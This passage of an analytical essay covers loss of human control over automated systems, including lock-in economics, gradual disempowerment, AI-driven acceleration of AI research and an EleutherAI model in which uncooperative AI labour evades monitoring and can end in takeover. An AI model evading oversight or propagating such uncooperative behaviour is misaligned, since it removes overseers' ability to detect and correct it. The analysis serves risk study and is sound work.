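Later studies support much of this, with some qualifications. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency or time pressure. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, in which a real car would travel about 60 to 800 metres. People respond faster in an emergency, but a designer who allows only for the average driver leaves the slowest drivers too little time.

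Some skills fade more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still fly the aircraft fairly well by hand, even with little recent practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking their position without the map display and recognising instrument failures.

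Skill may also fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres before and after doctors began using an AI system that points out growths in the bowel. When doctors examined patients without the system, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of them before it was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent after a few months of using it for other patients. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

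Simulator practice can help operators handle failures that someone has anticipated. Bainbridge saw no role for the operator in handling unforeseen faults in fast processes. She argued that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Circuit breakers and deliberate slowing

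A market circuit breaker is a rule, set in advance, that halts trading when prices move too far, so that buyers can return and traders have time to think. The best-known evidence that circuit breakers work is the five-second pause in the E-mini. Duffy credits it with stopping the fall, but had an interest in saying so as CME's chairman. A fund that follows the same index began to rise at almost the same moment without any pause of its own. It may have followed the futures, or both may have been about to recover anyway.

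The other circuit breakers worked less well that day. At that hour, the market-wide breakers could trigger only if the Dow Jones index fell by 20 per cent, and it fell by just under 10 per cent. The New York Stock Exchange's slowdown did not stop the fall in shares such as Accenture. Duffy thought this was because other exchanges had no matching rule. Two weeks later, Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the Senate that the SEC and the exchanges were working on limits to how far any single share could move before trading in it paused.

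A circuit breaker can also cause the fall it is meant to stop. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market reached both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it did so less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell before a halt traps them. The two limits were close together and within the range of an ordinary bad day. A five-second pause is much less open to this objection because it traps nobody for long.

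Trading halts work because prices stay where they are while nobody trades. An operator cannot hold a grid's voltage or an aircraft's pitch still for five seconds to think, so the only way to gain time there is to slow the process or keep it further from its limits.

Some exchanges have tried slowing trade permanently. In 2016 a new US exchange, IEX, sent its data through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds. In *To slow, or not to slow?*, Johnson (2017) considers the aim of reducing the fastest traders' advantage reasonable, but warns that nobody knew how such delays would affect the whole network of exchanges. In one half-second of trading in the energy company Suncor, three bunches of delayed price reports arrived a few milliseconds before three sudden changes in the price, the last a collapse. Programs that relied on the slower reports may have wrongly treated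 each bunch as a burst of new activity. This single example predates IEX's delay and shows only an association.

A person needs about a second to notice a change and react, which is nearly 3,000 times as long as a delay of 350 microseconds. The delay makes competition between machines more even but doesn't make people any more able to intervene.

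## How growing dependence makes choices hard to reverse

Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their trading system at any moment. A government can likewise order an end to electronic payments, but once shops have stopped taking cash and banks have closed their branches, doing so would halt most trade. The government still has the legal power, but using it would now do more harm, and past some point no government will accept that harm. People can lose control this way over decades, without any accident, while the technology works well and they are glad to have it.

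### Increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how an early choice can become fixed. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it. Such a choice has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people make it. Many technologies have increasing returns, because makers learn from experience or users benefit from sharing a standard.

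Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example adapted from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People choose one at a time between technologies A and B, and each person is equally likely to prefer either. The one they prefer is worth 10 to them if nobody else has it, and the other is worth 8. Each technology's value rises by 0.1 for every person who has already adopted it. At first, people follow their own taste. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even those who prefer B do better with A. Everyone then chooses A, which economists call lock-in, and its lead grows by one with each new adopter.

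Until one technology wins, the lead goes up and down randomly, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. On average, about 440 people choose before that happens. Neither technology is better, so the winner depends on the order in which people happen to arrive.

| A's lead | Chance that B still wins unaided | Subsidy needed to attract someone who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 10 | 26% | none |
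| 20 | 2% | none |
| 21 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 98 |

When A's lead reaches 21, a government could reopen the contest with a subsidy for B of just over 0.1 per person. By the time the lead is 1,000, the subsidy has to be nearly ten times what the technology was worth to its first user, and the government has to keep paying it while B catches up. Arthur points out that this makes it hard to keep both technologies in use, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one can drive out the leader.

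Some technologies get more expensive as they spread. For example, hydroelectric power does because engineers build on the best sites first. When two such technologies compete, people tend to choose whichever is behind, and the two share the market. Two technologies can also share a market if both stop improving after a while. Arthur thinks petrol cars may have beaten steam cars through increasing returns. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars, and large American manufacturers switched to petrol.

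### Does lock-in do harm?

In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 per adopter, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Every newcomer sensibly chooses A. After 90 adopters A is worth 19, but B would be worth 31 if the same people had all chosen it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that somebody could make money by preventing this. With these figures, an owner of B could win the first 20 customers with discounts totalling about 63, and would then need to offer no more discounts. After 90 customers, B would be worth 21 more to each newcomer than A, so the owner could raise the price and recover the cost of the discounts. They argue that if nobody can profitably move people to the better technology, staying with the old one is efficient once the cost of switching is counted. They said nobody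 had shown a real case of harmful lock-in that people could have profitably escaped.

Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David had argued that QWERTY won largely because typing schools first taught eight-finger typing on it, and that it then shut out the superior Dvorak keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for a large Dvorak advantage came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put the advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Puffert notes that they never answered David's point about the typing schools. QWERTY may well have won by chance, but typists seem to be little worse off for it.

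The standard railway gauge has a similar history. George Stephenson took it from the horse-drawn coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers have favoured a wider one.

Puffert's main reply to Liebowitz and Margolis is that people often can't foresee which technology will turn out better. A technology's owner would pay for discounts to attract users only if it expected the technology to improve enough to justify them. David had already suggested that lock-in can happen before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth.

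Whether economists call the outcome efficient also matters little to a controller. If switching would now do more harm than good, people are right not to switch, but they have still lost an option that was once easy to take.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the value of waiting

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

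In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that comparing average costs and benefits makes an irreversible decision look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the value of keeping a choice open. Suppose a town is considering a technology that brings a benefit of 5 now. Later it will either bring another 20 or do 30 worth of damage, with equal odds.

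| The town's choice | If the technology proves good | If it proves harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt it irreversibly | 25 | −25 | 0 |
| Wait until the facts are known | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Adopt it now and drop it if harmful | 25 | 5 | 15 |

Waiting is worth 10 more than committing, even though the town gives up the early benefit. The gain comes entirely from what the town learns. If it waited and learned nothing, the technology would still have an average value of −5, so the town would turn it down and end up with 0. Arrow and Fisher call the extra value of keeping a choice open while information arrives "quasi-option value", which is 10 in this case.

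Most choices lie somewhere between irreversible and free to undo. If dropping the technology costs *c*, adopting it now is worth

*15 − c/2*

because the town has to pay half the time. Adopting at once is better than waiting as long as *c* is below 10. If *c* is between 10 and 30, the town should have waited, but will still drop the technology if it proves harmful. Above 30, dropping it costs more than the damage it does, so the town keeps it.

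Now suppose that *c* starts at 1 and doubles every year as people come to depend on the technology. If the town learns the facts after three years, *c* is 8 and early adoption was worth 11, slightly more than waiting. If it learns them after four years, *c* is 16 and early adoption was worth only 7. After five years, *c* is 32 and early adoption was worth 0, the same as the irreversible choice, even though the town is still legally free to change its mind. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that stay easy to correct. If *c* stayed at 8, the town could adopt early no matter how long it took to learn the facts.

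Waiting helps only if people can learn a technology's effects without using it. Otherwise, a town that waits learns nothing and ends up with 0. It may do better with a trial. Suppose the town irreversibly adopts the technology at a tenth of full scale and learns its effects. It gains 0.5 at once, then either gains the full 20 or loses 3, for an average total of 9. However, a small trial may not reveal harms that appear only when everyone depends on the technology.

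Delay can also be irreversible. If an epidemic grows beyond what contact tracers can handle while officials study a new test, the officials may be unable to recover what they lost by waiting. In the town's case, if this kind of loss from waiting exceeds 10, adopting is better than waiting even if the adoption is irreversible.

These calculations assume that the town decides for itself. When firms or countries compete, each may have to adopt a technology to keep up, even if all of them would rather wait.

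### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition of this kind could lead humanity to lose its influence over the future without any AI system seizing power. People deliberately influence economies, cultures and states by voting, shopping and protesting. But Kulveit and colleagues think these systems serve people mainly because they can't run without human participation. That reason disappears if AI does the work better and more cheaply.

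In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income. Firms make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI replaces most workers and makes most business decisions, firms that insist on human oversight may lose business to firms that don't. People might remain rich for a while as the economy grew, but a shrinking share of its output would be for them. In the worst case, they could no longer afford the land and energy that AI-run industries were also competing for.

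Merely expecting automation can make it harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes a similar argument about software. Firms that replace staff with AI save money at once, but still depend on people to check and maintain what it produces. If they hire fewer beginners, there will be fewer experts later, when they might want to reverse the decision.

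Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, this limit no longer holds, and harmful ideas could also change faster than people learn to resist them.

States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to present-day states that are funded by oil and depend less on their citizens. Automated police and armies would weaken another check on the state, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Citizens might still vote while AI systems drafted, interpreted and enforced the laws.

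Using one of these systems to fix another can make matters worse. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money to spend, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. Handing over decisions is not enough, because, as the paper notes, people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. People could lose both their influence and the means of restoring it while still holding formal authority.

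*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will probably compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against independent AI systems. Such teams could win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

### Who would lose power, and would they resist?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own property. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't require AI systems to own anything, since a human owner can keep the profit from a business they run unsupervised. On this view, a few owners and officials are more likely to end up with nearly all the power. With truthful AI advisers, the leaders of a handful of countries and companies should see their own disempowerment coming and agree to prevent it. The essay's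 rough guess is that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what people intend, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and in the scenario the state has less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. People can also keep a formal title after losing the influence that came with it. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who has little say in how the government spends them. But British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of power.

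Concentration of power among the owners of AI systems is more plausible than loss of control to the systems themselves, since it doesn't require the systems to escape their owners. The difference may be small for everyone else, because they lose their influence in both cases.

The essay also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have AI to help them. It adds that handing decisions to AI that really shares people's aims could give them more of what they want. Both points have force, but the first assumes that responding will stay practical. In this scenario, the means people would use to respond, such as strikes, taxes and refusing orders, lose their power. In the town's example, the facts would have been useful in year three but were useless by year five, when people learned them.

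Kulveit and colleagues therefore want early measurements, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and how complicated laws have become. They admit that nobody knows the thresholds beyond which human influence is badly compromised, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They think legal limits on AI would mostly delay it. Companies have more reason to evade a limit the more profit it costs them, and countries with strict limits may fall behind countries without them.

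Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario only reinforces the danger, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In real societies, people organise, fight back and act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose their place to AI may cause an upheaval before AI can replace them. Events could then take a different course or reverse.

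This criticism is a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. However, Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and argue that companies would counter it by using their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička shows that there may be a conflict, but not that the people resisting would win. They would have the best chance while employers and governments still needed them.

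### Choices that could last for good

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make some choices last indefinitely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can. The paper defines a feature of society as locked in if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before some moment and much less uncertain afterwards. This includes cases where rulers could change course but never will.

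Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarises how this might work. A country or alliance that dominates the world writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. It makes all police and military machines obey the AGI, then stores copies of it in many places. If the working versions drift from their original purpose over the centuries, it can reload an early copy to check them, much as if Americans could ask the framers of their constitution what they meant.

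MacAskill adds other ways that choices could become hard to reverse. Rulers might live indefinitely or run as software, and people might choose the values of the beings who succeed them. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them. Past regimes fell because of deaths, inventions, disasters and rivals, and advanced technology could remove most of these causes. This is MacAskill's reply to the objection that the effects of present choices will wash out over time, as they usually have. An unpredictable process can still settle into a lasting outcome, as a roulette ball settles in one slot.

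A ruler could start with temporary control and extend it until it became permanent. A world government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

Whether this works depends on how fast the government's risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in each period, the government has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and is certain to lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. Each period is twice as long as the last, so even a constant 10 per cent risk per period means that the yearly risk roughly halves from one period to the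 next. Permanent control requires the yearly risk to fall much faster than that, and no past government provides evidence that it can.

The AGI would also have to apply its constitution correctly to situations its writers never imagined. Spain's automatic defences failed in that kind of situation in 2025. Stored copies could preserve a purpose exactly without making it suit new circumstances.

Even some people who take lock-in seriously have called the case for it thin. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky listed it among the weakest parts of his argument that this century could shape the very long-term future, and described his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". At the time, he could cite only informal notes by Riedel, who later made a fuller argument with Finnveden and Shulman. MacAskill isn't confident that the events needed for lock-in will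 happen, but considers them likely enough to matter.

If permanent lock-in is possible, the town's calculation applies to values too. People who fix their values for good give up whatever they would have learned later, including any discovery that they were wrong. But MacAskill points out that leaving the question open can also seem reckless, because a worse regime might lock in its own values first.

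## AI research that speeds up AI research

The speed of AI progress partly determines how long people have to notice that they are losing influence and do something about it. At leading AI companies, AI now writes most of the code and helps run the experiments. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the process accelerates itself.

### The argument from speed

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, explains how speed alone could make AI a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Its first premise is that advances in AI may change technology and society very quickly. Faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response that is better than a random one. Events could eventually move so fast that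 people have almost no part in them. The last premise is that the future will probably be bad for people if they no longer help choose it.

The speed in question might be how fast AI systems act, like the programs that crashed share prices in milliseconds, or how fast developers produce new systems. It might also be how fast AI produces other inventions, such as weapons, or how fast society changes as a result. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was worried by scenarios in which highly capable systems arrive soon after the first serious warnings, so that the warnings would have less effect on research and policy.

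Grace and colleagues list several objections. AI will probably speed up both the dangers and the work of detecting and responding to them. As in the example of the gardener's growing crew, this is enough only if the response compounds fast enough and starts early enough. Some parts of a response, such as passing a law, may not get much faster.

Another objection is that deliberate steering may have little to do with whether civilisations survive. Nobody planned the industrial revolution, and humanity survived it. But people who adapt without a plan also need time, because they have to see what is going wrong before they can change their habits or institutions. The objection therefore weakens the last premise more than it weakens the claim that speed reduces control.

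The last premise has a further weakness, because people can also steer fast events through rules they set in advance, as they do with reactor shutdowns. The argument therefore also needs the claim that such rules will fail in a world changing this fast. The failure of Spain's grid defences makes that claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

Grace and colleagues also point out that the destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so anyone predicting it has a heavy burden of proof. The argument for worrying about AI would also justify worrying about many other technologies, and it isn't clear that AI will speed up progress much more than they have. A feedback loop in AI research would be a reason to treat AI differently.

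A difference in speed alone wouldn't prove that people had lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares what AI systems can do with the capacity of people and institutions to control them. The gap can widen while safeguards still have an adequate margin, or stay the same at a level that is already unsafe. Neither AI capability nor the capacity for control has an agreed scale of measurement.

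### Doublings that take less and less time

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, because designing machines is intellectual work. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

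Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put numbers on a narrower version in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that AI systems do all the research but have a fixed supply of computer chips, so they can improve only the software. Whether progress then speeds up depends on *r*, the number of times the software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research effort. In the simplest model of this kind, each doubling takes

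*2^(1/r − 1)*

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.7, each takes about a third longer than the last, because ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. If *r* is 1.7, each takes about three-quarters as long.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each one after it takes three-quarters as long as the last.

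| Doubling | Time taken (months) | Finished by month | Efficiency, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 27.8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 32.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 36.6 | 32 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 39.5 | 64 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 41.6 | 128 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 43.2 | 256 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 45.3 | 1,024 |

The doubling times add up to no more than 48 months, however many doublings there are. If a regulator always takes three months to respond, the software improves by less than a fifth during its first response. After about 37 months, the software more than doubles during each response. By month 45, the regulator can't complete another response before the formula gives infinite efficiency.

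Davidson and Houlden don't expect infinite progress, because there is a limit to how efficient software can get. They guessed that such an explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, similarly notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict many years of progress within months.

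### What could stop the series

The simplest limit is work that AI can't do. If AI did 80 per cent of research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only five times as fast. The series in the table requires AI to take over the remaining work.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, but companies can't build chip factories and data centres as quickly as they can rewrite code. If researchers can identify the best ideas only through large experiments, a fixed supply of chips could hold research back no matter how many AI researchers there are.

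Experiments and training new models also take time. Suppose this means that no doubling can take less than two months. The series then stops accelerating after the seventh doubling, and growth becomes ordinary exponential growth. But the software still doubles faster than the regulator can respond, so a limit that prevents an explosion may come too late to preserve control.

Diminishing returns could come earlier. If *r* fell to 1 after the third doubling, each later doubling would take about seven months, so a three-month response would always take less time than a doubling. If *r* fell to 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. A controller most needs to know whether any of these limits takes hold before the doubling time falls below the response delay.

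Danger doesn't rise in proportion to efficiency. A system might become much cheaper to run without gaining any ability that makes it harder to control, or a small improvement might give it such an ability.

### What researchers measured in 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

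A steady doubling time means exponential growth, however fast, whereas the doubling times in the table shrink. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so the pace seems to have changed little during 2026. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

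The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research takes this kind of judgment, so fast progress at coding may not carry over to all of AI research.

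Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR looked for the loop more directly at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

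The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

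Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive with it. If AI sped up 55 per cent of the work by that much and gave no help with the rest, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies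 go faster. McCandlish largely agreed with METR's main point, that AI is speeding up the research but it's hard to tell exactly how much.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

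In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International, which reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), uses the term to mean AI that helps build its successors.

### Can all of these be right?

AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company needs increasing research effort to keep its pace, and AI could supply the extra effort. Google DeepMind's steady index would then be compatible with Kavukcuoglu's remark. The remark also came later and may refer to newer models.

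The companies also had different starting points. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

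Estimates of AI progress also depend on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in Anthropic's progress and an otherwise unchanged rate. Including the unreleased models rules out that reading. An outsider who waits for public releases therefore measures progress with a delay, and the delay matters more as progress speeds up.

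Measured AI progress depends on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the success rate of AI agents on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October 2026, from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

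These figures imply that OpenAI's agents succeeded half the time on tasks that take people roughly two hours, less than a tenth of the 27 hours METR reported. Naam attributes part of the difference to METR's timing of generally skilled programmers, since an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. The gap is wider if the agent has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Naam calculates that agents could then handle tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, whereas benchmark-based estimates would suggest several hours. Naam adds that the limit at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's time horizons would predict.

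OpenAI's success rates at longer tasks rose at a pace closer to METR's. If the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose evenly, it took about three months to reach 23 per cent, the rate in March for tasks half as long. Agents seem to be improving quickly at sometimes completing long tasks, but slowly at reliably completing short ones. A company can use agents that sometimes succeed if people check the results, but it needs reliable agents to run the research loop without people.

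Sources still disagree about what caused the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but spending also covers experiments, staff and AI agents. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, which an analyst could count either as higher spending or as AI speeding up research. Even so, the claim that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration is hard to reconcile with the claim that higher spending would have produced it anyway. Anthropic redacted the part of its evidence that might settle the question.

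The published figures don't show whether *r* is above 1. One doubling of the pace could be the start of an accelerating series or a one-time improvement. To tell which, researchers would have to see whether the pace doubles again, and how soon. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic, but its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

METR published the report 85 days after its first day at Anthropic. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 70 per cent over that period. In a review published the same day, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though Anthropic's August report had denied this. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how each new model could arrive sooner, leaving less time to check that it is safe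 before it helps build the next.

### Cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

AI systems that help build their successors can pass on their own faults. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, presents a mathematical model of this concern. The model divides the AI labour that builds new AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Uncooperative work makes future systems harder to oversee or correct, and tends to produce more uncooperative work. The model classifies each task separately, so one AI system can contribute to both pools.

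Cooperative systems and people accidentally produce some uncooperative labour, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative labour also reproduces itself, a process called self-propagation. People and cooperative systems build monitoring tools to counter both, and fix the misbehaviour they find. Uncooperative labour works on evading these tools. AI systems also become harder to monitor simply by growing more complex.

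Without human labour, the share of new AI labour that is uncooperative is roughly

*(1 − f)[l(1 − q) + sq]*

where *q* is the present uncooperative share, *l* is the rate of leakage, *s* is the strength of self-propagation and *f* is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. When *s* is 1, uncooperative labour reproduces itself as well as cooperative labour does.

EleutherAI estimated that monitors observe misbehaviour in about 2.5 per cent of cases and miss half of all misbehaviour, so *q* starts at 5 per cent. It put *l* at about 0.06, *s* at 1 and *f* at about 0.28, and assumed that human labour currently contributes five times as much to AI development as AI labour. Human work has leakage but no self-propagation. Under these assumptions, about 5 per cent of new AI labour is uncooperative, the same as the present share. If people stopped contributing and nothing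 else changed, the formula would give 8 per cent. The share can therefore rise as AI takes over research, even if AI makes no more mistakes than people do.

As the uncooperative share of AI labour rises, evasion improves and *f* falls, which lets the share rise further. But as long as cooperative labour dominates, it keeps finding and fixing misbehaviour. In the central case, these two feedbacks balance when about 25 per cent of AI labour is uncooperative. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 per cent as high-risk.

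| Change to the central case | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | about 25% |
| Self-propagation 3 to 4 per cent stronger | takeover |
| Self-propagation more than 30 per cent weaker | under 10% |
| Half as much leakage | about 10% or less |
| Three times as much monitoring | under 10% |
| Fixes about six times as fast | under 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour self-propagates | about 1.5% |

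Takeover means that uncooperative labour replaces almost all other labour. Such a small change can cause it because the model has a tipping point. Solving the equations for the central case gives a stable share of uncooperative labour near 25 per cent and a threshold above 90 per cent, beyond which takeover follows. As self-propagation gets stronger, the stable share rises and the threshold falls until they meet near 45 per cent and vanish, as the fish stock's stable size and threshold did when the catch became too large.

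Faster fixes alone have limited value, because developers can only fix misbehaviour they have found. Even with extremely fast fixes, about 8 per cent of the labour stays uncooperative. Improving the starting conditions, for example by having people make fewer mistakes now, doesn't change the long-run result.

The model measures time in doublings of AI labour instead of months, so EleutherAI concludes that faster AI progress would compress the same sequence of events into less time. This holds only if developers also fix misbehaviour faster. EleutherAI estimated from Anthropic's published tests that known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months, and assumed that AI labour doubles every five. If AI labour doubled every two and a half months and misbehaviour still halved every four, developers would get only half as much fixing done per doubling. Under the model's equations, the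 central case would then end in a takeover.

### Reasons not to rely on the forecast

The model's author puts little weight on its output as a prediction, mainly because the result is very sensitive to leakage and self-propagation, and nobody knows either well. There is some evidence about leakage today but little about how it will change. There is almost no self-propagation today, and the author expects it to increase but has no clear indication of how much. EleutherAI set *s* to 1 partly because it had no strong reason to choose another value, and an error of 4 per cent in that value is enough to change the outcome.

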